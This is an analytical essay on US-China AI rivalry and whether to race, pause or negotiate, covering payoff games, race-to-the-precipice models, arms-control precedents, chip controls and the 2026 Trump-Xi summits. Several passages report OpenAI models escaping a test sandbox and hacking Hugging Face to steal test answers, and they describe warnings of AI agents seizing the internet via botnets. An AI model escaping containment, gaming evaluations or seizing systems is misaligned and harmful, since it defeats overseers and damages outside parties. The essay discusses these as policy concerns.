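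China's experience suggests that a country can regulate AI and still advance quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese AI regulation as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models, and judges that it didn't dramatically slow innovation. China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, which undercuts hawks who cite its progress as a reason to avoid regulation.

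In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that giving up safeguards gains almost nothing, because AI leads disappear within months. His evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But tests on which every good model scores near the top exaggerate such convergence, and the lag measured in months has shrunk much more slowly. A short lead also complicates the case for slowing down, because it leaves less time for safety work before the rival catches up.

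### Who is asking for a slowdown, and of whom

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an argument in which one speaker keeps proposing a treaty with China and the other keeps denouncing a unilateral pause. He then quotes three prominent advocates. The activist group Pause AI wants an international treaty that China signs. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wants major powers to declare themselves willing to stop, in large enough numbers that none falls behind by stopping. The researcher David Krueger wants a conditional agreement among companies, then one between the United States and China. Alexander says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause and challenges critics to name someone who does.

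The appeals from inside the AI companies in 2026 mostly fit his description. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself too fast for society to manage, and stressed that others must be able to verify it. In its report, Anthropic said that one lab stopping alone would achieve much less, according to a summary by Fudan University.

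On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. A week later, employees of several rival labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had more than 1,300 signatures by September. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Anthropic's staff were the most likely to sign, at about 10%, compared with roughly 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google, according to a tally quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

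The warnings grew stronger in September, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The passages Axios quotes from the two statements don't mention China, and someone who thinks a lab is about to build something uncontrollable may well want it to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

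Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, comes closer to the policy that hawks fear. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed it, or at least its direction, within nine hours. Amodei supports limited unilateral restraint, in which democracies slow down even before China agrees to, but by no more than their lead. If they slowed any more, he writes, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. Senator Bernie Sanders' push to make the most advanced AI illegal may go beyond that limit, because Congress can't impose the same ban on Beijing.

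David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, though by his own argument that would help China. If they didn't slow down, he said, the appeal was a bid to capture their regulators. Leading companies could benefit from rules that hold back their competitors, so his suspicion has some basis.

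### How much of the lead a pause would use up

A simple formula shows what Amodei's limit involves. Suppose that American labs lead by L months and stop for s months, and that a share c of Chinese progress depends on copying them. If the copied part stops when the Americans stop, Chinese labs advance by only (1 − c)s months during the pause. The remaining lead is:

L − (1 − c)s

With a six-month lead and a four-month pause, the United States would keep two months of its lead if Chinese labs copied nothing, four if half their progress came from copying, and all six if all of it did. China would catch up after a six-month pause if its labs copied nothing, and after a 12-month pause if half their progress came from copying. Amodei's limit corresponds to no copying (c = 0), the most cautious assumption.

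Nobody has measured c. It seems to be well above zero, because DeepSeek released its answer to OpenAI's o1 four months later and Chinese labs allegedly ran millions of exchanges through Claude. But those labs can also build very large models of their own, which suggests that c is well below one.

The formula also makes a pause look safer than it is. During a pause, a lab six months behind could still learn from the six months of American work it has yet to match, and keep distilling models already on sale. Even a lab that only copied would catch up in six months before getting stuck. A rival's reliance on copying therefore does more to stop it from overtaking American labs than from catching up with them. An American lab could reduce the problem by keeping its newest models private, though it would lose some sales.

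The United States has had one brief test of unilateral restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after internal models hacked outside systems in July, and largely resumed once they strengthened their safeguards. China's Kimi K3 still fell from third place to ninth between July and mid-September. This shows that a short pause need not give China the lead, but it is little evidence about the effect of a six-month pause.

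Even if China caught up, it would still need to turn its position into power. Armies adopt AI so slowly that a Chinese lead of a month or two would matter little outside cyber operations, unless recursive self-improvement had begun. But a pause would also be most useful for safety after that point, so the disagreement is hard to settle by pointing to the size of the lead.

### Two games

Whether China would slow down depends partly on whether it would gain by racing alone. The table shows two sets of made-up payoffs for one state, where higher is better. The other state faces the same choices and payoffs.

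| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This state races alone | 5 | 3 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If Beijing holds back, Washington gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Beijing races, Washington gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for Beijing, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the dilemma to the labs as well as to the two countries.

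In the stag hunt, a state would rather both sides hold back than race alone, so its best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above two thirds. A state that gives its rival even odds of holding back should race, because racing is worth 2.5 and holding back is worth 2. At 80% it should hold back, because holding back is worth 3.2 and racing is worth 2.8.

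A shared risk of losing control of AI can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. For example, the payoffs could be the same as in the dilemma, except that if either state races, there is a 10% chance that people lose control of the result, which both states value at −20. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20, or 2.5, which is less than the 3 each state gets if both hold back. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, because racing together is worth −1.1 and holding back alone is worth −2. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above about 64%.

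If two states racing each other cut more corners than one racing alone, the case for restraint gets stronger. If the chance of losing control rises to 20% when both race, for example, racing together is worth −3.2, which is worse than the −2 from holding back alone. On those numbers, a state should hold back whatever its rival does.

The conclusion depends on the numbers, and people disagree about them enormously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is a tenth of that would again face the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks living under Chinese domination would be nearly as bad as losing control would still face the stag hunt, but would need far more confidence that Beijing would hold back too. If domination were valued at −18 instead of 0, holding back would be the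 better choice only if the chance that China did the same were above about 97%.

Both governments also have to see the danger. If Washington feared losing control and Beijing did not, Beijing would still prefer to race alone, and in the 10% example Washington's best reply would be to race too. Alexander thinks China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. If he is right, the mutual pause he supports faces a serious obstacle.

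The Center for American Progress is more hopeful. Its argument relies on Beijing's interest in keeping the Communist Party in power, which an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten, so it holds even if Beijing is untrustworthy. The Party probably worries more about a reckless American lab than about its own. In his July 2026 speech, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Weeks later, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as China's conditions for talks. In it, CCTV called for distinguishing "a genuine security threat" from mere competition in technology. Beijing might want that distinction to protect its labs from American rules, or because it is prepared to limit only the dangerous capabilities.

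### How much safety a leader can afford

A state that races rather than holds back can still choose how careful to be. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in their model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, every team suffers a disaster.

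The teams also differ in *enmity*, written e, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know each other's capability, and a leader ahead by Δ, the leader's safety level is:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or below, the leader takes every precaution. A hostile follower will gamble on an unsafe AI rather than let the leader win, so the leader has to cut its own precautions until the follower no longer wants to take that gamble.

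Both the hawks and their critics can use this result. A bigger lead makes the leader safer, which is a good argument for export controls and for guarding model weights. Lower enmity also makes the leader safer, so there is a good argument against telling officials that the other side's success would be a catastrophe. The model assumes that the first powerful AI settles everything and that every precaution slows development, so its percentages shouldn't be taken literally.

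Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Treaty inspections that revealed how close the race was, without limiting what anyone could build, might therefore make both sides less careful.

### Germ weapons and missiles

Dodge and Hochberg support their claim about cheating with two historical cases, German rearmament under the Versailles Treaty and Soviet arms control. Versailles fits their argument about inspection badly. By their own account, the other powers knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the will to respond, so better monitoring wouldn't have helped.

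The history of biological weapons is a better precedent for them, but they don't use it. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. Soviet leaders then expanded their programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The West learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, beginning in 1989.

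This is almost exactly the story that Dodge and Hochberg tell about AI. A law-abiding country stopped, while its rival signed a treaty, cheated, and hid the work for years in ordinary-looking laboratories. But the Soviet Union gained very little by cheating, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack and germs are hard to use on a battlefield. Giving up frontier AI would also be a far larger sacrifice than Nixon's, since his country didn't much need what he gave up. The case is therefore good evidence that a rival may cheat, but weak evidence that it would gain much by doing so.

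Treaties with inspections did better. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and American inspectors kept a permanent watch outside a Soviet missile factory. Under the START treaty of 1991, both sides completed deep cuts in long-range weapons on time. The Soviets did cheat on the treaty that limited missile defences by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

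These agreements held for years between states that distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do. Washington eventually left the intermediate-range treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. But complying didn't leave the United States helpless, since it could see the violations and withdraw.

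Nuclear treaties could work despite some cheating because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles wouldn't have changed much. But if one secret training run could produce an AI system that rapidly improved itself, inspectors enforcing an AI treaty would have to catch nearly every violation.

### Whether anyone could check

Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can inspect every use of a model. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, similarly argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that a nuclear programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, while AI depends on data, algorithms, compute and talent spread across the world economy. He accepts that serious advocates want a conditional, mutual slowdown, but thinks it would fail because neither government would hold back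 unless it could confirm that the other was doing so too.

Limits on training the largest models would be easier to check than limits on use, because frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and a building full of those chips is hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the ideal technical checks don't exist yet, but argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace them. The obstacle is therefore largely political, since both governments would have to let a rival's inspectors into their most valuable facilities, where the inspectors might learn important secrets.

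*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification and draws on 18 expert interviews. It treats how to combine the checks as an unsolved problem, since a badly chosen set can add weaknesses instead of covering for them, and says that researchers have barely examined many practical details. The proposal needs more research before the United States and China could adopt it as an inspection system.

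Chip smuggling could hide a lot of compute from inspectors. The Institute for Progress projected that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Inspectors would also have to account for chips made in China, whose makers don't report their output to Washington. And a cheating lab might make progress with better algorithms or by distilling existing models, both of which need far less hardware than training a frontier model from scratch.

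But Dodge and Hochberg can't rely on these difficulties as much as they do. They say that computing power isn't amenable to inspections or ceilings, yet they want to keep chips from China, including those "already in the wild", which requires knowing where the chips are. Their best reply is that imperfect export controls still slow China, while a treaty that can be evaded slows only the side that obeys it. That is true of a treaty with no inspections, but less so of one that lets the United States detect a large violation within months and resume at full speed.

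Quick detection can make restraint the better choice even in the prisoner's dilemma, if the two states play it repeatedly. A state that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 in that round. If its rival then starts racing too, the cheater gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, so the next round cancels its gain and each one after that leaves it further behind where it would have been. This argument fails if a single round of cheating could produce a decisive strategic advantage, because there might be no next round. Verification is therefore most promising for an agreement made early, before either side is close to a system that could give it that advantage, and *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the verification tools to be ready in advance.

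The two governments have so far agreed only to things that need little verification. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that at their September summit in Washington they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Amir argues that such commitments don't depend on trust, because an army that lets its own machines escalate a conflict endangers itself first. For the same reason, if China kept them, that would show very little about whether it would honour a limit on training, which it might gain by breaking.

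## Accepting the rivalry without racing to AGI

Someone can agree with the hawks about China's ambitions, the PLA and Taiwan and still see no reason for the United States to build AGI as fast as it can. AGI appears in none of the five premises of the case for the race frame. Yet American politicians often treat "China is our rival" and "we must get there first" as the same claim.

The inference needs four more premises:

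1. AGI is near.
2. The country that builds it first gains something lasting.
3. That country can control what it has built.
4. Speed is the best way to stay ahead.

### How well the missing premises hold up

The premise that AGI is near has become much easier to defend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group (2026), in *Recursive Self-Denial*, is a little more cautious. It thinks models can't yet build their successors without people, but may be getting close.

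History counts against the premise about a lasting gain. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander notes that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race, and he got rich, but the balance of power didn't change and every developed country now has electricity. A supporter of racing would answer that AI, unlike electricity, may be able to improve itself. Rhodium Group says the fundamental question in the American debate over chips is whether full recursive self-improvement would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have more gradual effects. Nobody has achieved such self-improvement, so there is no direct evidence either way.

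The premise about control looks weaker than it did a year ago. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks people can build AI safely if they take enough time, but that view, coming from the head of a leading AI company, is a reason to doubt that the winner of a sprint would control what it built.

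The premises about gain and control also conflict, because a more powerful AI system gives a country more reason to want it first but less reason to expect to control it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

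The premise about speed gets the least attention and is probably the weakest. A country can also stay ahead by guarding its secrets, attracting researchers or keeping chips from its rival. Moving faster at the frontier also gives followers more to copy. It widens the lead only if the leader gains more from each advance than the countries that copy it a few months later.

Suppose someone gives each premise a 70% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. An advocate of racing could fairly say that a 24% chance of a huge and lasting gain is worth a lot of effort. But the same made-up numbers give a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that AGI is near and its builder can't control it, which would be a disaster whether or not being first was worth anything. The advocate therefore also has to argue that China would build AGI anyway, and no more safely. That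 may be true, but it depends on how many chips Chinese labs have and how closely they follow American labs, and American policy affects both.

### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the plainest official statement of the inference from rivalry to racing for AGI. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

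The Commission wanted Congress to let the government sign large multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. But it offered no specific investment strategy, Tong reported for Reuters in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. The Commission was proposing to build AI smarter than any person, but its recommendations included nothing on AI safety, alignment or how anyone would control such a system.

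The analogy with the Manhattan Project also supports racing to AGI less than it seems to. American scientists hurried to build the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first, but they discovered towards the end of the war that the Germans had not come close. The evidence that Beijing is racing to build AGI is poor too, even if several Chinese companies are trying to build it.

The proposal is no longer at the top of the Commission's list. In 2025 the first recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The technology chapters of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, cover data and China's attempt to control every layer of AI "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's summary (2026) lists no AGI programme. The AI recommendations it lists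 include independent security reviews before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, and a requirement that companies selling advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales aren't using up manufacturing capacity American buyers need.

A change of personnel doesn't explain this. Randall Schriver and Mike Kuiken, who discussed the AGI proposal with Axios (2025) soon after its publication, are now the Commission's chair and vice chair. In August 2026 Kuiken called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation, according to a Reuters interview relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). The commissioners now give priority to more ordinary ways of competing, though they haven't necessarily changed their minds about AGI.

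### Four alternatives

At least four groups accept the rivalry but reject a race to AGI. They disagree about most of the missing premises, though all deny that speed is the best way to stay ahead.

| Policy | Is AGI near? | Does being first bring a lasting gain? | Can the winner control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete on adoption | Leaves this open | Doubtful | Leaves this open |
| Restrict chips and spend the lead on safety | Probably | Yes | Only with enough time |
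| Deter any bid for dominance | Possibly | Yes, unless rivals stop it | Doubtful |
| Negotiate a slower pace | Possibly | Leaves this open | Doubtful without more time |

### Competing on adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the historical case for the first policy. He argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, changes the balance of power mainly by raising productivity across a whole economy, which takes decades. The country that spreads the technology most widely benefits most, and it often isn't the one that makes the most famous breakthroughs.

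Ding's examples are quite persuasive. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine-based manufacturing through its industries, helped by its large supply of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because it was ahead in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips. It didn't, he argues, because American businesses adopted computers more widely.

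On this view, a government should train large numbers of ordinary engineers, help small companies use AI and buy it for its own agencies. Having the best model for seven months matters much less. China's planners seem to think similarly. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that the planners' goal is to put AI to use, not to reach AGI.

The adoption policy weakens the case for relying on US chip controls. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that open models reduce the computing power a factory needs to use AI. Chinese manufacturers can therefore keep collecting industrial data and using it to improve their AI, even if they can't buy the best chips. The paper concludes that even successful controls on training may not prevent China from gaining an advantage this way.

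Adoption also makes it harder to say who is winning. The House Homeland Security Committee found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that are hard to track. If productivity is what counts, the United States gains when an American manufacturer gets good results from Alibaba's Qwen, but the committee sees this as dependence on a rival. Both views are reasonable. Which matters more depends on whether Beijing could use that dependence to apply pressure, which is hard to do once a company has downloaded the model.

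American officials have used the race to justify spreading technology as well as building it. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes that David Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Someone who favors racing could therefore accept much of Ding's advice, but would object that his history contains no technology that speeds up its own development. Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten, though he doesn't want an all-out race. He argues that China's lead in robots and drones would look much less impressive if American models became superintelligent while Chinese ones were still approaching that point.

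This is a serious objection, because Ding's process takes decades and recursive self-improvement might take months. But a superintelligent system would still need factories, power and people willing to use it, and a country that had spent years putting AI to work would have more of all three. Adoption is a good policy if AGI is far away, and would be useful but not enough if AGI is near.

### Restricting chips and spending the lead on safety

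Dario Amodei's view is much closer to that of the racers. He accepts that AI may soon improve itself and that it matters who gets there first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he wants to slow down enough to make the technology safe, and to hold China back so that the United States can slow down without China getting there first.

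He proposed three steps in September:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
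- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn from them what could go wrong. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

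Amodei's slowdown plan would gain time by restricting China's access to chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington in his essay to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of China's hands, and to act against smugglers and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Rhodium Group estimated that strict enforcement of measures like these, along with an end to H200 sales, would raise the American advantage in computing power in 2027 from six times China's total to 12 times.

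That doubling would gain about four to seven months, by Alexander's rough conversion of computing power into time. That estimate is generous, because the same conversion implies that a sixfold advantage is already worth at least nine months, and Chinese models are only about seven months behind. But even four months would allow a good deal of testing. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

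The benefit of chip controls could fade. Rhodium Group expects that by 2030 strict controls would leave the United States with 17 times China's computing power if China's chipmakers do badly, but only five times if they do well. Under a looser policy that let Chinese firms rent chips from American cloud companies, the United States would have five times China's computing power in the first case and three times in the second. China's progress would therefore matter at least as much as American policy by then, which is a reason to use the lead soon.

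Alexander adds that some safety measures could protect the lead. Better security at data centres keeps out Chinese spies as well as hostile AI, and chips that report their location would help officials catch smugglers now and monitor a treaty later. He says people worried about AI safety "actually want to win the race with China", because anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should be reluctant to let a dictator have it. He disagrees with advocates of racing about whether speed is the way to win.

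Critics have attacked Amodei's motives as well as his plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is ahead in the commercial race that its chief executive wants to slow down. He agrees with Amodei that competition between companies makes the dangers worse, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. His objection is a good reason to have a government regulate the industry instead, but it has little bearing on whether the industry should be regulated.

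Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, takes the opposite view. According to Rhodium Group, he and his allies see recursive self-improvement as an ordinary step in AI's development. They argue that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance and lose a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Nvidia makes money from those sales, but the argument has some merit, especially if the contest lasts for decades. It is weaker if the next two years matter most, because Chinese chipmakers would have little time to catch up.

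Someone who favors racing would ask why anyone should give up part of a lead for safety. If AI research is about to speed up, a month spent on safety now might mean losing what would be years of progress at today's pace. The best reply is that the same acceleration leaves less time to notice that a system is unsafe. That reply works only if companies use the time for safety, and each will be tempted to use it to catch up with its American competitors. Amodei's plan therefore relies heavily on its second step, which no company can take alone.

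Beijing has no reason to like the plan. China's commerce ministry answered the September essay within two days and, according to Stan, called it a Cold War script. This makes the third step difficult, since Amodei wants China to cooperate with a plan that keeps China behind. He seems to think cooperation will become more likely once China can't win by refusing it. In December he said he would support a full pause only if it was verifiable and global and included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

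### Deterring a bid for dominance

Amodei wants to keep a lead, but Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let another use such a lead to dominate it. If China saw the United States about to build superintelligence, it would expect either to live under American domination or to suffer when the Americans lost control of it. Either outcome would be bad enough that China would try to stop the project, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one.

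*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a stand-off in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. It calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A worried state would begin by spying on the rival's project. It might then quietly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. If both sides knew this would happen, neither would gain by sprinting for superintelligence. They could still compete in ordinary AI, drones and chip manufacturing, and they would share an interest in keeping the most dangerous systems away from terrorists.

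The three authors reject an AGI Manhattan Project because satellites would spot a large secret facility in the desert and China would have a strong incentive to sabotage it. They think the Commission overlooked that China could respond.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in that it is less clear what would trigger a response. A missile launch is unmistakable, but Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum rather than a single threshold, and labs have used AI for years to write code and run chips more efficiently. If an American lab crossed a line that China had set for responding, Chinese officials looking at its buildings would see no change. Deterrence would fail if they set that line too late, but they might attack an ordinary commercial project if they set it too early.

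Sabotage may also do less than the strategy requires. A company that keeps copies of its model elsewhere might lose only weeks of work. Someone who favours racing would respond to the threat by protecting the data centres and spreading the work between them, but this would give the rival more reason to attack soon. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that the strategy is supposed to prevent, so each side might doubt that the other would do it.

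The paper's description of the danger is more convincing than its solution. Even if nobody announces a policy of sabotage, a government that openly seeks a decisive strategic advantage should expect its rival to act against it. This makes a sprint to AGI riskier than the Commission's proposal implied.

### Negotiating a slower pace

The Center for American Progress wants to ease the same fear by agreement. In a report published before the September summit, it accepts that the two countries are competing fiercely and that China has a long record of taking other people's technology. It argues that safety researchers lack time, rather than chips, energy or money, and that neither country can safely create that time without the other. Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, also favours negotiating with China.

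The think tank proposed five modest results for the talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI;
- a working group on slowing the frontier, with a date for its next meeting;
- a declaration that both sides should publish research on alignment and on controlling AI;
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi about losing control of AI.

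American officials would begin by briefing the Chinese on the Hugging Face attack and taking their questions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in the report, thinks honesty about such incidents is a powerful way to influence China. The Center for American Progress favors publishing alignment research even if China keeps its own secret, because a Chinese model that escapes human control could harm Americans too.

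Its claim that alignment methods give no long-term competitive advantage is doubtful. The technique that taught chatbots to follow instructions came partly from alignment research, and it made them far easier to sell. A lab that learned to make AI agents reliable would have a better product. If it published its method, the PLA would have better agents too, though publishing may still be right.

The racers' main objection, which Bessent made, is that China won't pause. They have good reason for doubt, because a limit on training is hard to verify. They might add that negotiations take years and that China could ask for better chips in return for talking. But none of the five proposals requires an American lab to slow down first. Someone who wanted to race could agree to a hotline and a working group without slowing down, which is roughly what the Trump administration did.

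### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their first summit, in Beijing in May, was mostly about trade and produced little on AI beyond an intention to talk. Officials planned an AI dialogue for September, with Bessent leading the American side, but one report shortly beforehand denied that it would take place.

The Washington summit in September produced the first new arrangements. A White House fact sheet announced a channel for AI incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the dialogue's name doesn't refer to superintelligence in the usual sense. Both governments confirmed the channel and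 said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The announcements covered the first of the think tank's five proposals and part of the third. The governments announced a red phone, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. They also announced regular talks, though about risks and benefits in general rather than about slowing down. They did not announce a definition of a genuine security threat or a commitment to publish safety research.

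Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The fullest account comes from Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that AI shouldn't have autonomy over major military actions, but "major" could be read in many ways. The pledge still goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

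Four days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department announced its toughest chip controls of Trump's second term. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in data centres outside China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this loophole. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Another provision makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*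 (2026).

Concern about superintelligence was probably not the main reason for the timing. Reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of renting American chips to Chinese customers, had just caused a scandal in which Huang lost his job at Nvidia, and Congress was likely to ask questions. Even so, the rule closed one of the gaps that Amodei had complained about in September. According to the official announcement from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore tightening controls on China while he was negotiating with China about AI safety.

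The meeting went ahead anyway and was friendly. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This is some evidence against the view that chip controls make talks impossible, but it is not strong, because Beijing had hardly had time to respond and the talks required very little of it. The United States had also left China a legal way to buy Nvidia's H200, though Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

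None of the three summits produced a binding limit on training, computing power or the release of models, or any way to verify compliance with one. The Trump administration also opposes global rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

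The summits therefore give only limited support to the policy of negotiation. They show that two governments can compete hard and still agree on measures that protect both, which some hawks had doubted. But neither government has been willing to offer a slower pace, so there is no evidence from the summits that either would accept one. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. An agreement there on which AI incidents each side must report would be a small step, but it would be a bigger commitment than any they had made so far.
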